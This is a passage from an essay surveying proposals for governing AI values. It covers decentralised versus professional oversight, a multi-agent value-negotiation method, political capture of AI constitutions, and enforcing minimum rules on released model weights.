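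Alex Chalmers examines that analogy in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He criticises activists who want communities to take authority over AI away from companies and regulators, an idea he traces to nineteenth-century anarchism. He objects that it is often unclear who belongs to the community. The people who turn up to participatory meetings tend to be activists, academics and professionals, and nothing stops an organised minority from taking over. Communities would also need computing power, technical standards and somebody to settle disputes about data. He doubts they could provide these by voluntary agreement.

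Chalmers still wants to spread power out, but among institutions that each have limited authority. One of his examples, which bears directly on the farmers and the anglers, comes from eastern Spain, where associations of irrigators divide the water within each canal and check that their own members comply. A tribunal that meets every Thursday outside Valencia Cathedral has resolved disputes between communities for at least five centuries. It supplies basic rules without taking over the associations' work. Chalmers would have bodies such as oncologists' associations govern the use of AI in cancer care. States would handle the few problems that no profession can, such as protecting the weights of the most advanced models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

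Peter and Devlin are much more hostile to existing institutions, but they also want limits on decentralisation. They would let a community own the video game add-ons that portray it, and withdraw them from a game it found insulting. But they think fully decentralising the voters' chatbot would be unhealthy, because voters might become more divided if every party ran its own. They would keep some central public oversight, which would settle disagreements when consensus failed. Both sides therefore accept a higher authority for decisions that affect everyone.

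They disagree about how much the labs' power can be reduced. Chalmers believes that nothing users do will break the labs' hold on the most powerful AI models. He hopes instead to make the labs answer to many bodies. A medical board could refuse to certify practices built on tools it considers unsafe, an insurer could charge more to doctors who ignored professional norms, and a public buyer could reject systems that fell below a professional standard. None of these measures requires a new law or control of any model's weights.

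But professions have interests of their own. A reader of Chalmers's essay pointed out that Ostrom's fishing communities both used the fish and wanted them to last, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge a driverless car would have a strong reason to call it unsafe. The same could be true of loan counsellors. That is a reason to limit what any one profession can forbid, and to let users and other bodies challenge its decisions.

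### Groups that negotiate their own values

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* instead lets groups form during the negotiation. Each person's agent holds numbers for how well each option serves each value and how much weight the person gives that value. Each agent also has a tolerance, which limits how much another agent's numbers can differ from its own before the two stop negotiating.

In the paper's example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. Asked how well a private car serves safety, on a scale from 1 to 7, they answer 7, 3, 3 and 1. They give safety weights of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. If a friend's own rating is r and her weight is w, her dissatisfaction with a shared rating of x is

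((x − r)/(1 − w))².

Someone who cares more about safety therefore minds more when the group moves away from her view.

The agents adjust their positions in rounds. In each round, an agent moves a little towards the current positions of the agents it is linked to, and a little back towards its owner's original rating. The pull towards the original rating weakens over time so that linked agents can settle on the same number. After each round, two linked agents drop their link if their positions differ by more than either agent's tolerance, and agents whose positions are now close enough can form new links. The agents that remain connected become a group.

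Each group settles on the position that minimises its members' total dissatisfaction, which is an average that weights each friend in proportion to 1/(1 − w)². If all four are tolerant enough to stay connected, they settle on about 3.1. If none of them will link to anyone 3 or more points away, the friend who answered 7 is left alone and the other three settle on about 2.5.

People can benefit from exaggerating their weights in this system. If the friend who answered 1 claimed a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.4, the group of three would settle on about 1.9. The method also compares the friends' weights before linking them, so an extreme claim would stand out, but claiming 0.7 would make her look more similar to the friend whose weight is 0.6.

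The researchers tested the method on 876 people who had evaluated energy policies for a Dutch municipality. The narrowest tolerance they tried produced 45 groups, many with only one member. Wider tolerances produced 8 groups, then 3, then a single agreement. When there were 8 groups, one group's favourite policy, becoming a supplier of sustainable energy for the whole country, was another group's least favourite.

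Satisfaction scores were generally better with several groups than under an earlier method that produces a single agreement. That is almost bound to happen, since putting each of the 876 people in their own group would satisfy everyone perfectly. The test didn't measure the drawback of dividing people, which is that the municipality may still have to choose one policy. The researchers suggest different policies for different areas, but that helps only if people who agree also live near each other.

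A second test treated 36 European countries as single agents and used survey data on religion, divorce and parenting by same-sex couples. The countries formed 11 groups, 2 groups or 1, depending on the tolerance. With two groups, most eastern countries, along with Italy and Portugal, leaned towards religion, and most western ones towards permissiveness. The paper reports that the more religious group was also more accepting of divorce and same-sex parents, which is the opposite of what one would expect and may be a labelling mistake. Treating each country as one agent also hides its minorities, whom multiple agreements were supposed to help.

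The method could help a credit union discover that its members want two assistants instead of one. But it links agents only by how similar they are, so it provides no way to deal with a group whose agreed values include cheating outsiders. Any limits on what a group may agree to must come from outside the method.

### Who writes the minimum rules?

Whoever writes and enforces those limits is again a central authority, and Thinking Machines' second premise is that somebody can capture any such authority. The natural reply is that capturing a short list of prohibitions gives less control over how assistants behave than capturing a full specification. Someone who controlled a list of five bans couldn't use it to make every assistant praise the government or treat a wedding as a waste of money.

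Full specifications seem to attract political interest. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons to expect American politicians to try to rewrite them. One edit can affect everything a future model learns, a politician's staff can mark up the text without technical help, and an amendment about patriotism or "wokeness" is easy to announce to voters. There is also no independent body to rule on disputes about what the labs' specifications mean.

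McMullan and Frazier argue that a law dictating a specification's political values would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The government could still require a ban on helping with crimes such as producing child sexual abuse material. It could also require labs to publish their specifications, and it could refuse to buy models whose values it disliked. So in the United States, there would be some legal protection against a short list of bans tied to criminal conduct growing into a list of approved opinions. Other countries' constitutions may provide much less.

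Prohibitions are also easier to check. Anthropic uses a few absolute rules partly because they make a model's behaviour more predictable and testable, though it warns that people or models can apply such rules badly in situations nobody foresaw. If a ban on helping to make nerve gas quietly became a ban on discussing chemical weapons at all, journalists could find out by asking the model about them. A gradual change in how sympathetically a model discussed labour strikes would be harder to prove.

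But a short list can still be broad. China's requirement that AI conform to core socialist values takes only a few words and can apply to almost any political subject. A captured list would also affect more people than a captured lab, because users can leave a lab whose specification goes bad, but minimum rules apply to every system. A short list is therefore harder to abuse only if each ban is specific and adding a new one is difficult.

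Making additions difficult also makes it easier to block rules that everyone needs. Suppose three bodies vote on every change, and bad actors have an independent 10 per cent chance of controlling each one. If all three must agree, the chance that bad actors can force through a rule is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, but the chance that they can block one is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. If two votes out of three are enough, each chance is 2.8 per cent. One government with influence over all three bodies would undo most of this protection.

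The labs want a part in writing the rules. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly called for limits on the most advanced systems. They know more than almost anyone about the dangers, but they would also gain from rules that only closed models could meet. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to give the public a role. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that is independent of both the labs and national governments. Independence from governments would make the assembly harder to capture but leave it without courts or police to enforce its decisions.

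*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to record objections in the constitution of a national AI model, such as one for Denmark. Each provision would have one of three labels: settled if deliberation has produced agreement, contested if a lasting disagreement divides groups in society, or underdetermined if the text deliberately leaves the matter open. Any participant could ask for a provision to become contested, but would have to show that the dispute is about values and not facts, has survived informed discussion, and belongs to a group and not just to individuals. The text would then include the minority's version alongside the majority's. If the same group kept ending up in the minority, anyone could see it and ask whether somebody had captured the process.

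This would suit a set of minimum rules well, because only settled provisions would bind everyone, and owners could choose between the versions of a contested one. But Beltoft and colleagues treat human rights and the absolute limits on an AI system as settled from the start. These would be the minimum rules, so people would have the least opportunity to object to the rules that bind everyone.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated attempts at sabotage. The constitution remained stable even when half of all citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the seats on the deciding committee were held by people with good intentions. The result is encouraging about trolls, but it assumes that the committee has not been captured, and someone has to choose its members. The researchers accept that no founding process can authorise itself, and ask designers to be open about who gave them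 their mandate.

### Rules for downloaded weights

AI systems also have to follow the rules, and even a willing developer can't guarantee that they will. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model built to be independent of commercial labs, whose training is based on a public constitution developed in the open, but doesn't promise that the model will always follow it. An owner who doesn't want the rules can train them out of a downloaded model.

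Even near-universal agreement on a rule doesn't build it into models whose weights someone else controls. Few prohibitions have wider support than the one on child sexual abuse material, and McMullan and Frazier note that every major lab already has one. Yet open image generators and language models remain a problem, as do closed models whose users have found ways around the safeguards.

Enforcement can instead happen where people use a system or share what it produces. Tang describes a project called ROOST, in which platforms such as Discord and Roblox can train their own local AIs to detect abuse material. The platforms share what they learn as text, which is legal to hold. They all prohibit the material, but each adapts its detection to its own users. This can stop the material from circulating on those platforms, but not from existing on someone's computer.

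For most owners, it would probably be enough to enforce the rules where the AI is used. The credit union has an address, a board and a licence to lend, so if its assistant treated members unfairly, a regulator could fine it or order it to stop using the assistant, whoever held the weights. Rules about fair lending, privacy or honest advertising can bind the organisation, so they don't need to be built into the weights.

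That doesn't work against someone who secretly runs a model to make a disease. Punishment would come too late, and they have no licence or insurance policy to lose. A rule against this works most dependably before release, while the developer still holds every copy and can leave out dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private. A staged release gives outsiders a chance to insist on the rule.

However, whoever can veto a release decides which base models every owner may build on. A captured regulator could approve models from companies it favoured and delay the rest for years, citing safety. This would be harder if the regulator could refuse a model only for failing published tests for a few listed dangers, and if developers could appeal to a court. Some tests would have to stay partly secret, because a detailed test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could be a guide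 to making them. Outsiders would then have to trust part of the regulator's judgement.
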